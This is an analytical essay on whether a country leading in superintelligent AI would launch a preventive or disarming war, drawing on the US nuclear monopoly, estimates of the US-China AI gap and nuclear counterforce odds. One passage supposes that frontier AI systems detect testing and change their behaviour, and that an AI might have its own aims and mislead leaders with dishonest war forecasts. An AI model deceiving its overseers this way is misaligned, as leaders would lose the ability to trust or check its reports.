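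In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School that, if Soviet aggression continued, the alternatives were war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He found submission unthinkable and said the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack, and he denied having urged immediate war. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter the next year. In 1959 Russell told the BBC that the charge was "entirely true" and that he didn't repent of it, and he blamed his memory for the denials.

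Perkins doubts that memory alone explains Russell's denials, since Russell had admitted in print in 1951 that he once hoped threats would work. He suspects that Russell confessed to the milder position to draw attention away from the harsher letter. Blitz thinks the early denials were accurate and that Russell later gave in to his critics' description of what he had said. Both readings fit the public record, but Russell's policy was risky under either one, because anyone who recommends an ultimatum accepts some chance of war, however confident he is that the other side will yield. Russell acknowledged this in the 1959 interview, when he said that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

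The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the bomb, apparently wanted to bomb the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. To those who asked "why not bomb them tomorrow," he answered, "I say why not today?" Blitz traces the quotation through two later books to a *Life* magazine article published in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. It is good evidence of his attitude, but it contains no argument about what would happen after the bombing.

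### The attempt at a settlement

The Truman administration sought a settlement while it had the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a panel chaired by David Lilienthal had drafted. The report assumed that inspectors could not reliably catch cheating if each country ran its own atomic plants, so it proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and operate all the dangerous plants. Any national mine or dangerous plant would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If a state seized the ones on its territory, the seizure would alert the others, which would have plants of their own to fall back on.

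Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present a plan to the United Nations that June, kept the authority and added sanctions against violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would take effect in stages, with other countries submitting to surveys, inspection and control first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

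The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order of the American plan and would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone discussed inspection. The Soviet Union declined to endorse Baruch's plan in December 1946, and the talks continued without result until 1948.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse the plan. America and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, so without a Soviet veto they could have voted to punish the Soviet Union. Inspections would have opened a closed country to foreigners, who would also have learned what to bomb. Stalin would have had to stop his project while the Americans still had theirs, and even after the last American bomb was gone, their scientists would have known how to make another. Stalin also simply wanted a bomb. Some historians doubt that the plan was a serious offer. Russell, who had welcomed it, later wrote that Congress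 had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would reject.

This is the commitment problem again, since whichever side went first had to trust the other to follow. An AI frontrunner offering to share control would face the same argument about who goes first, and it might be harder to settle because a copy of a model's weights is easier to hide than a bomb.

### After the monopoly

The United States could do far more damage to the Soviet Union a year after losing its nuclear monopoly than it ever could during the monopoly. By June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union still had little means of striking back, because it could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

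The government considered preventive war that spring in NSC-68, a secret review of national strategy written by a State Department team under Paul Nitze. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. His team still rejected an attack, because it judged that atomic bombing alone would not force a surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. The team also thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", and that even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just. It expected that building a satisfactory international order afterwards would be hard.

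The subject came up again under President Eisenhower. In 1953, a year Peter Gilbert discusses in *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum. That September, Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that a permanent arms race might force them to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. He decided that this duty did not require it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes him on what such a war would involve: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

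### Which explanations fit the record

The shortage of bombs explains much of why the United States did not attack in 1946, when its nine bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, but it explains less about 1950. The Office of Net Assessment also objects that a government determined to exploit its monopoly would have put more resources into making bombs. Even with more bombs, the United States might not have won. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but leave the public's will to fight largely intact, and perhaps strengthen it.

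If Harmon was right, the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive advantage. Superintelligence would give its owner one once the owner had used it to develop weapons good enough to defeat every rival. American restraint before 1949 is therefore weak evidence about how a government would behave if its planners told it that victory was certain.

Throughout the monopoly, the Soviet army could have responded to an American attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, since most American troops had gone home. Under the 1946 war plan, American forces would have withdrawn from Europe. By 1948, planners hoped for a fighting retreat that would stop at the Rhine. NZPA's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes* (1947), a press report from Amsterdam, describes Russell's warning that if war came once Russia had a store of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy Western Europe while America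 bombed it. Even if the United States had won a war to protect its own cities from a future Soviet bomb, it might have lost allied cities such as Paris.

The Office of Net Assessment asks why the West let its ground forces stay so weak if it didn't intend the atomic monopoly to make up for them. That is a fair question about policy in 1945, but in 1948 Truman had to decide with the army he had. Fear of Soviet retaliation against Western Europe seems to explain the record best, because it applied both before and after the Soviet atomic test, and NSC-68 gave it as a reason. Superintelligence would remove the same fear for an AI frontrunner only if it could stop its rival's military forces as well as its AI programme. Otherwise the rival could still retaliate against the frontrunner's allies, and a rival with nuclear missiles could also strike the frontrunner itself, which Stalin could not do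 to the United States before 1949.

Some Americans probably waited because they thought they had plenty of time. In the two-country model, an advantage that declines slowly gives its holder much less reason to fight. But in mid-1948 the CIA was allowing for only two to five more years of monopoly, and Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, had told the National War College in January 1947 that Soviet atomic weapons were a few years away. The Office of Net Assessment points out that governments later worried about an Iranian bomb even over a ten-year horizon. An AI frontrunner whose rival was months behind would have much less time to wait.

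The Office of Net Assessment thinks moral aversion mattered most. After Pearl Harbor, Americans saw themselves as people who fought back when attacked, and many officials said that "of course" the country couldn't wage preventive war. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But Gentile thinks Truman was projecting the later doctrine of deterrence back onto years when planners mostly thought about how to win.

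The dismissal of Anderson and the official reaction to Matthews suggest that the taboo was real. It is much harder to say whether it would have held if an attack had seemed certain to succeed with few losses, because Truman never had that option. NSC-68 raised both moral and military objections to an attack. Superintelligence would remove the military objection, leaving a democratic government with only the moral one, which might weaken if the attack would kill few people. The moral objection would be less likely to restrain a frontrunner that doesn't answer to voters, such as the Chinese leadership or an AI acting on its own.

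Nobody had a convincing plan for the Soviet Union after its defeat, either. The 1946 war plan provided for an invasion if bombing failed. To keep the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb, the United States would have had to occupy or inspect the largest country on earth, probably for decades, and Harmon expected the bombing to unite its population. AI could make inspection easier, and a frontrunner that only wanted to prevent rival AI might not need to govern anyone. But it would still have to watch B's scientists and chip factories indefinitely, and other countries would have to tolerate this.

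Finally, some officials didn't think the Soviet Union had to be defeated. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued that its leaders believed communism would win in the end, so they felt no need to hurry. He thought patient containment could restrain them, while blustering threats might leave them unable to back down without humiliation. The Office of Net Assessment thinks Kennan's view of Stalin as less reckless than Hitler helps explain why preventive war got so little consideration. Officials who shared Kennan's view were in effect rejecting the third premise of the argument for disarmament, that B will be dangerous once it has caught up. A better AI would not change what kind of rival A faces. But Kennan was describing a rival that could safely wait, and B might not be able to if it saw A pulling away during an intelligence explosion.

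### The limits of one case

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace context and what doesn't generalize, which disappoints policymakers looking for lessons. The American nuclear monopoly is a single case under one president. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly on the bomb. Military, moral and political reasons for restraint all applied at once, so the record can't show which of them were necessary to keep Truman from attacking.

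The results of restraint are also hard to judge. It was followed by an arms race but not a nuclear war. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the two sides eventually built tens of thousands of warheads. Blitz recounts that in April 1948 Russell ranked a stable division of the world between the two blocs as the best possible outcome, but thought it unlikely and said he expected a war. A few years later he put the chance of war at six to four. The division lasted until the Soviet system collapsed.

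That outcome is evidence against the claim that war was inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about how large the risk was, since a dangerous policy can turn out well once. The Office of Net Assessment notes that the case for having acted in the 1940s will look much stronger if nuclear weapons destroy more cities.

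## Misjudging how large a lead is and how long it will last

A frontrunner considering whether to disarm its rival has to estimate its chance of winning now and how much of its advantage it would keep if it waited. It may attack and fail if it overestimates its current superiority, or win an unnecessary war if it underestimates how long its lead will last. The opposite mistakes could lead it to hold back when an attack would have served its aims.

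Armies have often overrated themselves. In August 1941, seven weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360.

The two-country model can be used to estimate how much such mistakes matter. In its main case, A had a 95% chance of winning, expected to hold half the stakes once B caught up, and gained from any war that cost less than 4 out of total stakes of 10. Suppose A's planners think their chance is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. Their average chance is then 77.5%, so war is worth 7.75 minus its cost. Peace is still worth 5.5, so the highest acceptable cost falls from 4 to 2.25.

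Suppose the planners are sure of the 95% but think there is a 40% chance that A would keep nine-tenths of the stakes without fighting. A's average later share then rises from 0.5 to 0.66, peace is worth 6.94, and the limit falls to about 2.6. If they have both doubts, the limit is about 0.8, a fifth of its original value.

The limit falls because planners who take their doubts about a 95% chance seriously will usually end up with a lower average. The chance can be at most five points higher, but it could be much lower. Uncertainty that leaves the average unchanged doesn't affect the limit, because the model uses only averages. Planners who thought 90% and 100% equally likely would act exactly as if they were sure of 95%.

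### When it pays to wait

Uncertainty also gives A a reason to find out more before it acts. Suppose war would reduce A's payoff by 2, and A still thinks its chance of winning is either 95% or 60%. Attacking at once is worth 5.75 on average, slightly more than the 5.5 from peace, so A attacks. If A could first learn which figure was right, it would attack at 95%, for 7.5, and keep the peace at 60%, for 5.5 instead of 4. Its average payoff would rise to 6.5, so the information is worth 0.75, three times what A gains over peace by attacking without it.

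But B keeps working while A investigates. If A's chance in the good case drops from 95% to 80% in the meantime, the average is back to 5.75 and A has gained nothing by waiting. If it drops further, A would have done better to attack at once. So a brief lead pushes A to act on worse information than it would accept with more time, even though an attack is irreversible and A could wait and still attack later, as long as its lead lasts.

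Information about how long the lead will last is especially hard to get in time, because the clearest evidence that B was about to catch up comes only after B has done so.

### How far ahead the United States is

Nobody has superintelligence, so nobody can measure a lead in it. The closest available proxy is the gap between today's American and Chinese models, which several organizations try to estimate in months.

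Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long ago an American model had first outscored the best Chinese model to date. Through the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download them), while the leading American ones are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI put it at four months on average between January and late May 2026, but the estimate depends on how the gap is defined. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. The gap in index points averaged 8, which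 is equivalent to nearly seven months because Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, as if the models were students sitting an exam. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looks only about two months behind.

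The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is somewhat longer on simulated attacks that require many steps.

The newest figures come from a late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies make their models harder to copy.

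| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
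| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement arises because companies release models at intervals, so scores rise in jumps. A Chinese model rarely matches an older American model's score exactly, so an analyst has to compare it with the American model scoring just above or just below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the trend lines because the other two methods overstate or understate the gap.

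Percentage gaps are even less informative. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3%, which it called the lowest on record. Both figures can be consistent with an eight-month lag. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of hard science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. The public test makes the two models look nearly equal because both are close to the maximum score.

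Opinions about the lead change faster than the lead itself. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in one coding comparison. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Soon afterwards, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. By November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap might widen. A government that believed in July that it had to act before its lead vanished would have been reacting to a trend that seems to have reversed within four months.

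### What the scores leave out

AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so two rivals could each expect to win a war.

Public scores may understate the American lead because, as Epoch AI notes, leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons. A Chinese laboratory could do the same, and A's planners would know about their own country's hidden models (if the companies told them) but not about B's. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. This can close a gap in the scores without closing it elsewhere, and Epoch AI finds that open models tend to fall further behind on private tests.

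Computing power is easier to count than skill, and the American lead looks much larger by this measure. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI estimates that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. But chips in one country can be used by customers in another. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese customers. The Chinese total would also leave out smuggled chips.

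Followers can shorten a lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, though several of the laboratories deny it. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American lead would be 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts it by about half. That would leave six or seven months, close to what Epoch AI measures, but the estimate is second-hand and nobody can observe what the lead would be without distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tests.

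A can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, as a frontrunner with superintelligence probably would. Theft of the model's weights is more dangerous to the lead, because B would then have the model itself rather than an imitation. A might not notice the theft for months, and would meanwhile think it was still ahead. The United States might also try to steal a model if it were behind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the country prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A stolen model would still need chips, so a thief with a tenth of A's computing power could run far fewer copies.

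Better security would therefore weaken A's reason to attack by making its lead last longer, at a much lower cost than a war.

Even a perfect measure of AI skill would not measure military power. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. It adds that AGI might not arrive at a single observable moment. Benchmarks in coding and mathematics give almost no evidence of whether A could find B's submarines. Hacking tests come closest to measuring a military skill, but they use simulated targets that no military is defending.

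Officials may not pay much attention to the scores anyway. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that the fear of losing comes mostly from China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data, and that these are smaller or less relevant than people think. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI.

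If Qian is right, American leaders are more likely to underrate how long their lead will last than to overrate it, which makes a needless attack the greater danger. But the anxious officials have some reason to worry, because benchmarks miss a good deal and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years before the CIA thought likely.

### Power shifts that the other side cannot see clearly

In their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why a weak state would arm itself if arming might provoke a preventive war. In their model, the weak state, B, decides whether to invest in a weapon that would change the balance of power, and its rival, A, sees only an imperfect signal of what B has done. If the weapon would harm A less than a war would, A tolerates it and B can arm in peace. If the weapon would harm A more than a war would and A can see clearly what B is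 doing, B doesn't arm because it knows A would attack, so there is no war in that case either.

War occurs when the stakes are high and A can't see well whether B is arming. B may then gamble on arming in secret, and A, knowing this, may attack without proof, sometimes when B wasn't arming. Debs and Monteiro's result therefore differs from the ordinary commitment problem, which doesn't depend on poor information. If B can choose whether to cause the shift in power, and A can observe that choice, the threat of war is enough to keep the peace.

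This is an argument for letting rivals inspect each other's data centres, but it applies less well to AI than to nuclear weapons. B can give up a bomb and keep its economy, whereas giving up advanced AI might mean falling behind in every industry, so B may keep developing it even if A can see everything and has threatened to attack.

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that when one side already has a new weapon, war is more likely if the coming shift in power is large, likely and durable. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one of them is expected to get it first and both fear a war after that. For an AI frontrunner, the likelihood of the shift is the important condition. A leader that gives B only a modest chance of catching up has less reason to fight, even if the consequences of B catching up would be terrible. The measurements above leave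 a lot of room for disagreement about that chance.

Their 2016 article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, extends the model to many periods, during which B works on a weapon and A gets imperfect intelligence about its progress. Since B may be far from success and war would harm A, A waits to attack until it believes B is close. If A overestimates B's progress, it attacks too early, and if A underestimates it, B gets the weapon before A acts.

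A might have only weeks to improve its estimate during an intelligence explosion, compared with years in a long programme. B could look safely behind in one report and be level in the next. If A expects this, waiting until B is close is no longer safe, and A must either attack much earlier, on weak evidence, or accept that it might miss its chance.

### The missile gap and Iraq

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a well-documented error about the balance of power. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American analysts expected it to build long-range missiles quickly, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them with boasts. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so nobody could rule this out. In September 1961,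 after receiving the first satellite photographs, analysts put the number at between 10 and 25, when the true figure was about four.

The United States responded to the imagined gap by building more missiles, not by attacking. Better intelligence then removed this false reason for fear, but it also showed that the United States was further ahead than it had thought, which is more worrying for the present question. That same month, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet force. The plan looked feasible because that force was so small. President Kennedy didn't adopt it.

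The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a clear case of a government attacking a weapons programme that no longer existed. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned in November, and by early March they had found no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said that they needed months, not years, to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

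Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 Iraq War to illustrate their theory, and it fits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than Western agencies had believed, so analysts in 2002 were unwilling to take a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein, who wanted Iran to think he still had weapons, did little to reassure them. It is less clear that uncertainty caused the war. Some members of the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and more months of inspection might not have changed their minds.

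The United States correctly judged that it was militarily superior to Iraq but misjudged how soon Iraq would become dangerous. Even by its own estimate, an Iraqi nuclear weapon was probably years away, so it had time to wait. An AI frontrunner with a lead of months would have a better excuse for not waiting, and its analysts would find signs of a rival's AI progress harder to detect than a centrifuge.

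### Whether superintelligence would measure the lead correctly

A superintelligence would probably do this work far better than the CIA did. It could combine satellite images, intercepted messages, and data on chip orders and power use, and perhaps infer from B's published research how far B had got. It would probably not have made the missile-gap mistake, since the missile sites were large and someone only had to look in the right places. Rendall and colleagues report that Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, which suggests that listing its limits in advance may be a waste of time.

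But no observer can find out everything A needs to know. A would struggle to detect a copy of a stolen model on a drive in a safe, because it uses no power and sends no messages. B's leaders may not have decided whether they would retaliate, and they might decide differently under attack than in an exercise. A won't have tested its new weapons against B's real defences, and doing so would reveal them. B might also have AI only slightly worse than A's, which it could use to plant false evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave one side entering a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Those systems could include the AI that produced the estimate.

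A's leaders would then have to decide whether to believe the estimate. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so accurate forecasts in war games would not prove that the AI was being honest about a real war. The AI might have its own aims that a war would serve. Human experts might not understand its reasoning well enough to check it, and if the leaders distrusted the AI for that reason, they would have to rely on human judgement again.

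Officials might also trust the AI system too much. Suppose it gives a 97% chance that a disarming attack would succeed. A weather forecaster's 97% can be checked against thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has ever fought a war of this kind, so the AI would have no comparable record. Officials who already wanted to attack would have little reason to ask where the number came from, and with B catching up they could say there was no time to ask.

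An accurate estimate could make A either more or less likely to attack. It would prevent an attack based on a false alarm about B's progress or an exaggerated view of A's strength. But if A really was far ahead and about to lose its lead, an accurate estimate would remove the doubt that might otherwise have held A back.

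## Nuclear retaliation as a reason for restraint

Even if A measures its AI lead accurately, it must also consider how B could retaliate after an attack. As long as B keeps its second-strike capability, it could destroy A's largest cities even if A won every battle.

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI would end this protection. They told 80,000 Hours that it probably won't. A could try to destroy the arsenal, block the launch orders or shoot down the missiles, and would probably combine these methods.

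### What the attack would have to hit

Missile silos are the easiest targets, because they don't move and A already knows where most of them are. But long-range missiles take about half an hour to arrive, and B can launch its own in that time if it sees them coming.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they move often and hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

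A has to deal with all of these at almost the same moment, because an attack on one part of B's forces warns the rest. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. That wasn't enough for a disarming strike, since the Soviet Union also had bombers and land-based missiles. The Soviet Union learned that its submarines were vulnerable partly from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and built quieter ones.

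### The odds of destroying 600 warheads

Suppose B has 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025 according to public estimates. If A has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and the outcomes are independent, six survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. At 99.9% per warhead, it rises to about 55%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, A's chance of missing any given warhead would have to be no more than about 1 in 12,000.

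| Attack on 600 warheads | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per warhead, independent | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.999 per warhead, independent | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.9999 per warhead, independent | 0.06 | 94% |
| One method that stops all 600 with probability 0.99, or none | 6 | 99% |
| 0.999 per warhead, with a 5% chance of an error that spares all 600 | 31 | 52% |

B might not be A's only nuclear rival. Russia has about 4,300 warheads, and its leaders might reasonably expect to be next if America disarmed China. If America attacked both countries with a success rate of 0.999 per warhead, its chance of destroying every warhead would be below 1%. If China were the frontrunner, the same success rate would give it about a 2.5% chance of destroying all of America's roughly 3,700 warheads.

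These odds are so poor because the calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. The fourth row of the table shows the result without that assumption. If A had a single method that disabled B's whole force 99% of the time and otherwise did nothing, six warheads would still survive on average, but A would have a 99% chance of escaping retaliation. An attack on B's command system might work like this. So an AI that found a single flaw common to all of B's forces could greatly improve A's odds, while steady progress in hunting submarines might make little difference.

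Dependence can also make the whole attack fail. In the last row, A is very good at destroying warheads but has a 5% chance of being wrong about all of them, perhaps because B has learned to feed false data to A's sensors. The chance of complete success hardly changes, but the average number of surviving warheads rises fiftyfold. This kind of error is a particular danger if the same AI system finds the targets, plans the attack and estimates the odds.

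### Whether AI could find the weapons or block them

Winter-Levy describes how AI might find submarines. Machine learning could combine data from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol areas those sensors don't cover.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have made a century of progress at the previous pace, putting it fifty years beyond what the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would otherwise have faced at retirement. That submarine would not yet have made its first deployment. The example shows how badly military planning could fall behind, but it assumes there is a century's worth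 of progress to be made. Research can't make seawater transparent to radar, though it might find some other trace that a submarine leaves.

B would also respond, perhaps by jamming A's sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies can protect them and sabotage A's equipment. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried that their submarines could be found at sea could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

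Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable even for a superintelligence. Intractability results usually concern the hardest version of a problem, and A needs to solve only the version B presents. But B can make that version harder by adding cheap decoys.

Missile defence has a similar weakness. B could use hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably, or so many decoys that A couldn't track them all. B could also avoid missiles altogether. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a government couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't intercept, apparently in part because of worries about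 American defences.

Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as separate ways to the same end, but A could combine imperfect versions of both. If an attack destroyed 99% of B's warheads and A's defences stopped 90% of the rest, A would be as well off as if a strike alone had destroyed 99.9%. B's best answer would be weapons that avoid both the strike and the defences, such as devices already hidden in A's cities, but keeping them there in peacetime would be extremely dangerous.

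### Whether AI could stop the order to retaliate

An attack on B's command system is attractive because it might disable hidden weapons without the attacker having to find them. *Against racing to AGI* also raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres especially quickly.

Fearon's main answer is to disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks much more rigorously. Alex Weisiger says in his paper for Perry World House that an AI would have no reliable way around this. Whether that is true depends on what counts as reliable, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. But sabotaging one plant is much easier than silencing every missile crew and submarine in a country at once.

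Even a successful attack on B's communications might only delay retaliation, because B would eventually repair them. Fearon therefore thinks A would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow B's government in the meantime. B can also prepare for losing contact with its forces. British prime ministers write letters of instruction for submarine commanders to open if an attack destroys the government. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If B has such arrangements, cutting its communications could cause the retaliation A was trying to prevent.

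Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people in charge of its nuclear weapons. In that case, he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems. He treats this possibility as fanciful, and someone who expects superintelligence to be extremely powerful would disagree with him most on this point.

A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, even if B did nothing. Fearon doubts that a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success, since nobody can rehearse such a strike. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting one, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single successful retaliation might be intolerable.

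Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, also thinks a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely because of the technical conditions it requires. If there were five such conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about one in three. But the conditions may not be independent, since an AI that could find every submarine would probably also be unusually good at breaking into command systems. Confidence that one condition would fail is therefore a better reason for doubt than the number of conditions.

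### Whether B would have time to respond

Most of these replies assume that B notices the danger and responds. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this assumption may be wrong. He thinks AI could make designing and building weapons so cheap that counterforce strikes become realistic by the mid-2030s, while a country behind in AI would be too slow to build countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree. According to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours, they think very fast AI progress could leave rivals vulnerable until those rivals adapt.

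Within days, B could send more submarines to sea, move its mobile launchers out of their bases and disconnect equipment. A fleet of underwater drones large enough to search the oceans would take far longer to build, and B would probably notice it. B therefore has a good chance of keeping its nuclear forces safe for the length of a brief lead, even if its rival can eventually find them.

A cyberattack, by contrast, wouldn't require A to build much hardware, and B might not see it coming. So if A's lead lasts only months, an attack on B's command system is probably A's most plausible route to a disarming strike. But with this route, unlike the others, a single mistake could leave B's whole arsenal intact.

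### Retaliation by other routes

B could hurt A without nuclear weapons. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Sabotage B had planted in A's power or water systems might still work after A destroyed B's missiles, although a country with superintelligence would be much better at finding it first.

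Biological retaliation is a more frightening possibility, because a government doesn't need missiles to start an epidemic. Fearon worries less about states using biological weapons than about terrorists doing so, partly because a state has to keep its own population from getting sick. This concern would restrain a government less if it believed A was about to destroy it. AI might help A develop vaccines quickly, but A would still have to produce and distribute them in time.

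B could also attack A's allies. North Korea's conventional missiles can easily reach Seoul, and China's can reach Taiwan's chip factories. B might prefer to attack A's data centres, since those produce A's advantage. A would therefore have to protect much more than its cities, and an attack that removed only B's nuclear forces would leave B with many of these options.

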